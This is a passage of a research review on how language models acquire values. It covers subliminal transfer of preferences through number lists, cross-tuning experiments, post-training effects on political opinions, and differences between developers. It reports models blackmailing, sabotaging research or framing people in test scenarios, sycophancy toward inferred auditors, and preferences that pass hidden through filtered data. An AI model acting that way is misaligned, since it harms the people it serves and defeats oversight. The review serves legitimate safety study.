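If the numbers had transmitted no preference, the share would rarely have exceeded about 4%. Some transfer therefore occurred in every row, so teacher and student don't need the same starting weights. But transfer between different models was usually small. The medians exclude the unsuccessful students, which are the majority in every row but the first.

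The largest drop comes from changing only the data order. The networks in the second row have the same design, corpus and starting weights, but their median gain is about a sixth of that between copies. Most of the advantage therefore comes from being the same trained network, not from having the same architecture.

Shared starting weights helped students pick up the teacher's preference in Pythia models, as expected from Cloud and colleagues' explanation. Tang and colleagues tested a preference for elephants in OLMo models with 1 billion weights and found that shared starting weights made no detectable difference. When teacher and student had learned from different corpora, 37% of students beat every control, whether or not they shared starting weights with their teacher. When teacher and student were copies of the same OLMo model, 86% did.

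Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, so the last row compares two model families, though the researchers call it a difference in architecture. The models also differ in size and corpus. The experiment included no state-space model such as Mamba.

The last row also covers only dogs, while the first four combine dogs, cats, lions and pigs. For dogs alone, Pythia models with different starting weights and data orders had a success rate of 14% and a median gain of 5.6 points. Switching to another family left the success rate unchanged and roughly halved the gain. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training on numbers that the students became worse at predicting normal text, so these gains may not carry over to ordinary training.

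### The same numbers, different learners

These results are evidence that the effect of training data depends on which model learns from it. The clearest test keeps the teachers and the numbers they generate the same and changes only the student. Tang and colleagues made 72 such comparisons among Pythia models and 15 among OLMo models. The student that shared the teacher's base model gained more at every stage of training in 70 of the Pythia comparisons and all 15 of the OLMo ones.

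Each network usually gained most from numbers generated by its own copy, so no network was the best learner with every teacher. Averaging each student's gains over all the teachers would hide much of this pattern, just as averaging over both corpora hid the difference between the invented architectures A and C.

Some networks also respond more strongly than others to teachers in general. The researchers saved 13 copies of a Pythia model at different points in its pretraining and trained each one on numbers generated by every copy. They gave each copy one score as a teacher and another as a student. The product of the teacher's score and the student's score accounted for 85 to 97% of the variation in transfer, depending on the model and animal.

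If a student's gain is its responsiveness multiplied by the teacher's strength, gains measured in percentage points will show an interaction between student and teacher. A student twice as responsive as another might gain 2 points instead of 1 from a weak teacher, but 20 instead of 10 from a strong one, so its lead grows from 1 point to 10. Measured as a ratio, its advantage is twofold in both cases, and the interaction disappears.

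The advantage of being a copy also depends on how the student learns. In another version of the experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from numbers the teacher had written, and copies had no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the student picked up more from the other model than from a teacher based on its own model.

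But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the preference was much less hidden. In a related test, the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from what the student learned, and almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one.

### Why would owls affect numbers?

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, consider two possible links between an animal and a list of numbers. One depends on meaning. For example, a teacher model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. The other depends on the teacher's particular weights, which turn "owls" into an arbitrary pattern of numbers, almost as a random network would. A copy of the teacher has the same weights, so training on that pattern makes it prefer owls too, but the pattern may have no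 such effect on a different model.

To test this, researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create new accidental ones. Adding noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This supports the idea of accidental links, though it doesn't show that they are the only kind of link in an ordinary model.

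The effect can occur without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model on numbers from a random-number generator. They had the training algorithm ignore the 27% of numbers that, by their calculation, would do most to discourage the answer "elephant". The model then named the elephant as its favourite 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs with different seeds or data orders, as one would expect if the links between numbers and answers are accidental.

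A purely random link between a teacher's preference and the numbers it generates would not explain why some preferences pass between models with different starting weights and data orders. It also fits poorly with the results of *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), because random links would make related preferences, such as emerald and green, leave unrelated patterns in the numbers. In that study, numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preference, and it was often a closely related one.

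*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that allows for both kinds of link. It found that instructing a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training a student on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. The vector has the meaningful effect of making the model favour cats, but it also shifts the numbers the model writes in ways specific to that model. Adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote under the same instructions.

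This also suggests a limit on what a student can acquire. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to a Qwen model did not make it name the animal, and students did not pick up those preferences from numbers either.

### From a favourite animal to a moral value

A favourite animal is very different from a moral value. It's usually a one-word answer to one question and involves no trade-off, whereas a value such as obedience should hold across many subjects, even when it requires a trade-off.

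The preference may be too unstable to count as a value. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or disappeared when the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. In one test, the prompt introduced the model as Qwen during training and as ChatGPT during testing.

A student model sometimes picks up a topic from its teacher without picking up the teacher's attitude toward it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared students of teachers instructed to love cats with students of teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. If obedience passed between models in this way, the student might mention obedience more often without approving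 of it.

The attitude did matter for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it. Attitudes can therefore pass through numbers, but not reliably. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, so their figures can't show how readily a moral attitude passes between different models.

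Most of a corpus also teaches values much more openly than lists of numbers do. Any capable language model can learn to predict the meaning of a sermon praising obedience, whatever accidental links its weights contain. Preferences seem to pass between different models more easily when the training text has meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that such transfer is possible when the teacher model answers a broad range of ordinary questions. Feng and colleagues add that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in those answers.

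The number experiments therefore probably exaggerate how differently two architectures would respond to the same moral text. They are more relevant when developers train one model on another's output, because a filter that removes every visible sign of a preference may still let the preference through, especially if both are versions of the same model.

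## How much of a model's values are set after pretraining?

Subliminal learning changes a model's preferences after pretraining, using data that seems unrelated to them. Post-training changes preferences with data that is clearly related to them, and it can largely determine which opinions a model states on the subjects it covers. On other subjects and in unfamiliar situations, what the model learned earlier still matters. This earlier influence can't be attributed to architecture alone, because a base model reflects the joint effect of its architecture, corpus and seed.

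### What happens in post-training

After fine-tuning a base model on example answers, developers usually use preference training, which relies on pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply marked as better.

Algorithms use these pairs in different ways. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict which reply people would prefer, then rewards the language model for replies that this network scores highly. It also penalises the model for moving far from where it started. DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no second network. For each pair, it increases this quantity:

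log (new ÷ old probability of the better reply) − log (new ÷ old probability of the worse reply)

If the better reply becomes twice as probable and the worse one half as probable, the quantity rises from 0 to log 4. Whatever the two replies have in common largely cancels out. If both replies support immigration but the better one is more polite, DPO mostly teaches the model to be polite.

### Swapping the later training of two models

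The experiment most like cross-fostering is cross-tuning, in which researchers fine-tune each of two base models on the other's post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. OLMo's usual fine-tuning data is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each collection with three seeds, making 12 models.

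They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, people show the framing effect if they prefer a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive rather than that 10% die. Most of these biases aren't values, though a few, such as favouring one's own group, come close.

Each test compares two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, both versions ask how much to allocate to some purpose, but one first asks whether the amount will be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, which is positive if the model shows the expected bias.

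Itzhak and colleagues call a model's 32 scores its bias vector. If we treat the scores as coordinates, models with similar biases lie close together. The six versions of OLMo should form one group and the six versions of T5 another if the base model matters most. If the fine-tuning data matters most, the models trained on Tulu-2 should group together, whichever base model they came from.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is the average over all models of

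(*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The researchers calculated the score from the 32 bias scores and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios.

| Grouping | From 32 bias scores | From 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
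| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model fits better in both columns, but even 0.104 is a low score. On average, the bias vectors of two models with the same base were only 11% closer together than those of two models with different bases.

Itzhak and colleagues also report a statistic that compares the spread in biases between groups of models with the spread within them. For 12 models, it implies that the base model accounts for about 22% of the variation in biases and the fine-tuning data for about 14%, while a random grouping would account for about 10%. The base model matters more than the fine-tuning data, but most of the variation must come from chance differences between fine-tuning runs or from interaction between the base model and the data.

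There is some sign that the base model and fine-tuning interact in a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its usual fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 positive ones. Fine-tuning brought out a bias whose direction depended on the base model. However, the base models may already have had such a bias and scored near zero only because they failed to follow the questions.

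### Why the swap isn't evidence for architecture

Biologists usually move young animals to foster parents within hours or days of birth. Cross-tuning starts after the model has been trained on nearly all the text it will ever see, so the developer that built the base model has also done most of its training.

OLMo and T5 differ in training corpus, size, tokenizer and design. OLMo reads from left to right, while T5 has one component that reads the whole question and another that writes the answer. OLMo learned to predict the next token, and T5 learned to restore missing stretches of text. Any of these differences could explain why versions of the same base model have similar biases. Chance in pretraining could also explain it. Each base model came from a single pretraining run, and the three seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so they don't measure that effect.

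Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. The two base models are similar in design and size, so the difference between them more likely comes from their pretraining data than from their architectures, though random seeds and smaller design details could still contribute.

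This second comparison also helps with a weakness of the main experiment, in which the researchers used LoRA. Because LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, it could have preserved the base models' biases. The developers of the Llama-2 and Mistral versions had adjusted all the weights.

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one design on several corpora but judged it too expensive. The existing *DataDecide* models would suit this experiment because they share a design and include several runs on each corpus. Cross-tuning a few of them would show how much of the base model's effect comes from the corpus and how much from the seed. To test the effect of architecture, researchers could give identical post-training to a transformer and a state-space model pretrained on the same text.

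### How example answers change opinions

Fine-tuning has a much clearer effect on the opinions a model states. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated.

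The researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and repeated the test throughout training. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

Training on WildChat made the models more neutral, and training on Alpaca made them more supportive. In the Llama model with 3 billion weights, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, while Alpaca raised it by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The shift towards neutrality was essentially complete after 9% of training.

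The examples had the same leanings. Of those on subjects similar to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither collection was meant to teach opinions about immigration, so developers can change a model's values while trying only to make it follow instructions.

Preference training on two widely used datasets usually had less effect. Most shifts on abortion, immigration and climate change were 12 points or less, but SIMPO, a variant of DPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. The better and worse replies in these datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so the algorithms could learn little about opinions from them.

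To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supportive and an opposed reply to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive replies as better, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SIMPO raised it by 15. PPO didn't change it, probably because PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. When they marked the opposed replies as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. The effect of the same preferences therefore depended on the algorithm and on the opinions the model already had.

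These results don't contradict the cross-tuning study. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much later training can change a model's values, and deliberately left pretraining out of the comparison. Two base models can both change a lot in later training and still end up with different values.

### Do different base models end up with the same opinions?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) the same opinion training. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

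The researchers rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and kept the other half for testing. They varied the share of training examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

Each base model was trained in five separate ways: on example answers alone, or on example answers followed by DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

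The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the trained models' answers were from siding equally with the two groups. Models that exactly reproduced the mix of opinions in their training would average 27.

| Groups and questions | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, covered in training | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Party, new | 18.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 |
| Education, covered in training | 37.3 | 29.5 | 35.1 |
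| Education, new | 9.2 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Religion, covered in training | 36.1 | 35.4 | 37.3 |
| Religion, new | 19.7 | 20.0 | 21.2 |

On the questions that the training covered, the three base models ended up nearly alike, except for Qwen on education. All three gave the majority opinion more often than the training examples did. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed closer to the mix of opinions in the examples.

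Preferences were weaker on new questions and depended more on the base model. For instance, OLMo's party preferences were about a third stronger than those of the other two models. The direction of the models' answers also varied more. Since the mixtures favoured each group equally often, a model with no leaning of its own should have sided with each group about half the time overall. Every model's average was between 48 and 52% on covered questions, but the averages ranged from 43 to 57% on new ones. Qwen sided with evangelical Protestants 43% of the time and Llama 53%, although that set had only 52 new questions.

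The models probably did not learn opinions in the ordinary sense. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, models trained on more of one group's answers usually agreed with that group less. The models had largely learned which option number to give. The near-identical results on covered questions are therefore better evidence that the models learned the same responses than that they acquired the same values.

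The experiment also can't show how much the training changed the models' original opinions, because before training the base models picked the first option on about 95% or more of questions, regardless of its content. Liu and colleagues did repeat the training with models that had already been through ordinary post-training. After fine-tuning on example answers, these models ended up within 7 points of those that started as base models, with an average difference of 2 points. The differences were larger after DPO and GRPO.

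The base model also affected how easily the researchers could remove a preference. They first trained 11 versions of each model towards different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, then tried to restore a balance. A second round of training on example answers could always do this with a roughly even mixture. With example answers followed by DPO and then GRPO, no final mixture restored the balance in 4 of the Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. When GRPO came before DPO, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so which base model was hardest to rebalance depended on the order of training.

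Even post-training data that contains no opinions can shift a model's answers a little. Liu and colleagues had Llama teacher models with opposite preferences answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller student models on each teacher's answers. On the covered survey questions, the teachers' answers were 63 points apart on average, compared with 6 points between OLMo students, 4 between Llama students and 2 between Qwen students. Unlike in the number experiments, students from another family (OLMo) picked up slightly more than those from the teachers' own.

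### What remains beneath a neutral answer

Models that give the same answers can differ in how easily a prompt changes those answers. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all favoured Democratic answers at the end of training. Some had learned that preference in the first stage, while others had started out balanced. When prompted to disregard their instructions and give the Republican answer, the models with the early preference switched in 14% of cases and the others in 39%.

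In models that learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones later, the later training hid the first preference without removing it. When the researchers partly undid the weight changes from the final stage, these models went back to Republican answers in 59% of cases, compared with 1% for models that had learned Democratic answers throughout.

Something similar may happen to opinions from pretraining. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's post-training. The base model had no consistent side and took on whatever voice the opening words suggested. It continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" by calling access a right. The post-trained model described Medicare for All in neutral terms and gave arguments on both sides about abortion.

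Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across 84 openings, the base model's positions along this direction varied more than three times as much as the post-trained model's. Tam then added activity patterns associated with progressive advocacy, or with attacks on Joe Biden, to both models. With the anti-Biden pattern, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. But in earlier work that Tam describes, amplifying the partisan direction itself made the post-trained model write partisan text.

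Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers but left it in place. The evidence is indirect, because Tam looked for the direction only in the post-trained model and didn't search for one separately in the base model. The study also covers just one model. The direction may represent knowledge about partisans rather than a partisan value, since a model needs to distinguish the parties' language to summarize either side fairly.

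Tam points out that studies reporting a left-wing lean in language models usually force them to agree or disagree with a statement. The same model may describe both sides when asked an open question. A single score can't show whether post-training has removed a lean or taught the model to avoid expressing it.

### When the situation is new

Behaviour is harder to train than stated opinions, because developers can't prepare a model for every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell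 to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

However, training on situations so close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma worked better. About 3 million tokens of these conversations cut misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples did, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

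Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model a job and tools to do it with. The model may have treated such a test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI on the web usually go. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

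Kutasov and colleagues also measured how training on Anthropic's documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs affected how often models blackmailed. A base model trained on these texts and then on a general set of example conversations blackmailed in 19% of cases, compared with 65% for one trained only on the conversations. Both models had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training text. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, much as the effect of good examples survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' models.

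Earlier text can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents described different specs. A set of good answers usually fits several principles, so the documents may have influenced which principle each model inferred.

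Anthropic's overall experience has been less encouraging than these results suggest. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of a particular experiment. It is compatible with the results on advice and stories, because Kutasov and colleagues found the methods behind those results after trying many versions of their training data, including several that worked badly.

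### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. General-purpose fine-tuning data rarely teaches a model how to respond to anchoring or framing, so differences between base models can survive fine-tuning. An example answer about immigration, by contrast, shows the model directly what position to take. In an unfamiliar job, the model has to work out which parts of its training apply.

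The strength of the training also varied, and the number of examples is a poor measure of it. Itzhak and colleagues used about 350,000 examples from Flan, but probably few of them had much to do with the biases tested. Liu and colleagues used at most 2,500 examples, but all were reworded test questions. Thousands of preference pairs may hardly affect a model's opinions if both replies in each pair take the same side.

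Studies that tested models only on the subjects of their later training found that this training had a large effect, while studies that also tested other subjects found more influence from the base model or from earlier text. There were exceptions. The advice conversations improved behaviour in very different situations, and Baines and colleagues' 164 fine-tuning decisions largely overrode a model's earlier training even in new cases. Later training can affect behaviour beyond its own subjects when it teaches a principle, good or bad, that the model can apply elsewhere.

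Talkie and its modern twin would allow a direct test of how much old text matters after post-training. Researchers could train both base models on the same example answers, including balanced ones about obedience in children. The two models might then give similar answers to a survey question about obedience. If the old text still mattered, the models would be more likely to differ on a subject the examples left out, such as how an employer should treat a servant who answers back.

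## Why do models from different developers hold such similar values?

Base models that receive the same post-training can end up with nearly the same opinions on the subjects the training covers. But developers normally choose their own post-training data, and their models still tend to lean the same way. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models from seven American and Chinese developers 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. All eight emphasized libertarian arguments more than authoritarian ones on social questions, and left-wing arguments more than right-wing ones on economic questions.

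Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan studied which arguments models gave when they didn't have to take a side. Using a list of 243 arguments, nearly balanced between the two sides, they recorded which ones each answer included, which remained as the word limit fell to 50, and how much space they took up. On average, 62.5% of answers to social questions opened with an argument from the libertarian side. The leftward lean on economics is less certain, because only nine of the 28 questions concerned economics. By one measure, Grok 4 leaned no further left than the list of arguments.

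Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight models from Google and Alibaba in 300 ways and in 14 languages. On average, most of the models scored on the libertarian left, but wording, language and answer format all affected the scores. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three tests but moved right when the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican. Part of the common lean may therefore come from models inferring the same kind of asker.

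Models were most similar on the advice situations that Huang and colleagues took from Reddit. The value profiles of their five American and five Chinese models correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

That contrast exaggerates how unusual the models are. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 110, so the human profiles contain much more chance variation. The average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. The models may agree partly because some kinds of advice suit most of the situations, and people recognise this too.

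### Five explanations

Several things could make models from different developers alike, and each leads to different predictions:

- If the transformer architecture produces the common lean, a transformer trained on very different text should have it too, and a state-space model trained on the web might not.
- If overlapping web text produces it, base models should already lean the same way, and corpora that different teams assemble should have similar political content.
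- If similar post-training produces it, base models should have weak or mixed leanings, and developers with different aims should end up with different models.
- If models acquire it by training on one another's output, they should resemble the models that supplied their data, and the lean should be weaker in models from before chatbots became common.
- If it comes from growing capability, strong models should agree more than weak ones, even when their developers have little in common.

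More than one of these could be true. Web text could give base models a slight lean, for example, and post-training could strengthen it.

### How political is the training text?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested the second explanation on OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families whose pretraining corpora don't overlap. They drew random samples of about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each corpus, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the researchers used Gemma's label when the two differed. They instructed the models to consider partisan vocabulary, the positions a document supported and what it left out.

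The researchers did the same for two of OLMo 3's post-training collections.

| Text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
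| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

More than 90% of each collection was neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. The post-training collections contained less political text than the corpora, and that text was more one-sided.

The labels came from language models, which may have the same lean as the models under study, so Ceron and colleagues checked the labels against news articles that people had labelled. The classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, mostly by calling them neutral, so the true imbalance is probably larger. They also counted documents from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets and found more from the left. This is weaker evidence, because the count included only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets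 were left-leaning.

The researchers then compared the text with the models' opinions. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state, environmental protection and restrictions on migration. For each policy, they calculated

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

If 70 documents support a policy and 30 oppose it, the stance is 0.4. To measure the models' stances, the study used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. It asked about each statement 2,160 times, with varied wording, and scored the answers from −1 to 1.

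Across the eight policies, the stances expressed in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. The corpora had nearly the same political profile even though different teams had collected and filtered them, but they differed in how strongly their text supported some policies.

The OLMo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.91 with those of its midtraining text. After fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those of the example answers. The correlation for Falcon2 and its corpus was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

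These results fit the web-text explanation well. OLMo 3's answers supported and opposed the same policies before and after post-training, so its lean didn't begin with post-training. The Pile dates from 2020, before chatbots had written much of the web, so chatbot output can't be the source of the dataset's left-leaning majority.

### Why the correlation doesn't prove cause

A correlation of 0.91 shows that OLMo 3 tends to support the policies its training text supports. But because the corpora are so alike, it would also match text it had never processed. If a model's stances correlate at *r* with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at *s* with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus is at least

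*rs* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(1 − *s*²)

With *r* = 0.91 and *s* = 0.96, the minimum is 0.76. A strong correlation with a model's own corpus is therefore poor evidence that this particular corpus shaped its opinions.

A finished model's stances could also match the web because the people who choose its post-training answers share the opinions of people who write there, even if pretraining had no effect. This is less of a problem for the OLMo 3 base model, which had not yet gone through post-training.

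Eight policies are also very few data points. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.59 to 0.98 for the base model and 0.80 to 0.99 after fine-tuning, so the increase from 0.91 to 0.96 could easily be due to chance.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the political text and train the model again, as Feng and colleagues did with partisan news and Reddit posts. Their experiment makes it more plausible that models get their shared political lean from the web, but it doesn't show how much of the lean comes from there.

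### Where developers' models differ

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then judged how favourable its own description was. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models answering in English did. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably.

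That comparison changes both the developer's country and the language of the question. When Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages, they still found differences between regions. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and environmental protection, and Alibaba's Qwen seemed more internationally minded than Baidu's model.

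These findings are compatible with the near-perfect correlations in Huang and colleagues' study, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average rating before comparing regions. Suppose one model rates four politicians 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and another rates them 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Their ratings correlate at 0.95. But if we subtract the average rating for each politician, the first model is left with 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, and the second with the same numbers with the signs reversed. Comparing only these remainders would show nothing but disagreement, even though both models prefer the same two politicians.

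Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of the differences. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, come closer by comparing seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models read about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' positions and asked which had acted less justifiably.

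Qwen 2.5's base model was close to neutral about China, with log-odds of −0.15. Post-training raised them to 2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. But only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and with seven developers the pattern could be due to chance.

The neutral base models are harder to interpret. Debevc and colleagues point out that a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, will look centrist once researchers average over different orders of the options. Liu and colleagues' base models picked the first option about 95% of the time. If Bladon and Bent's base models did something similar, they could have had preferences that the test missed. Qwen's large shift is still good evidence that post-training can create or bring out a national preference.

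Other evidence shows that models' attitudes to countries also come from their training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) reports six studies on how government control of the media affects models through their training data. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Both people and data seem to matter, so the title of Bladon and Bent's paper is too strong.

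Output from early base models suggests that training on web text doesn't make every answer left-leaning. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) examined summaries that OpenAI's base GPT-3 wrote in 2021. GPT-3 recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for immigration control. A corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents still contains plenty of both, and a base model can reproduce either view.

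Models from different developers also differ in their judgments of everyday morality. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six developers rate the wrongness of behavior in 116 situations on a scale from 0 to 4. The situations included a student copying a classmate's exam answers (unfairness) and an employee joking with competitors about the company's bad year (disloyalty). A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same situations.

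The models generally judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward in post-training, but cannot test this.

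Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found a similar divide in seven older models. They gave each model 200 random personas that varied in characteristics such as religion, age and occupation. On questions about harm and fairness, about 90% of the answers still fell on two neighbouring points of a six-point scale. On questions about group loyalty, authority and purity, 62% to 68% did. The models therefore agree most on harm and fairness, and vary more on values that people also dispute across cultures.

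### Do stronger models become more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models' preferences converge as the models become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices, they estimated a utility for every outcome, with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then

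Φ[(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) ÷ √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)]

The function Φ turns the gap between the utilities into a probability, which is 50% when the gap is zero and 84% when the gap equals the combined spread.

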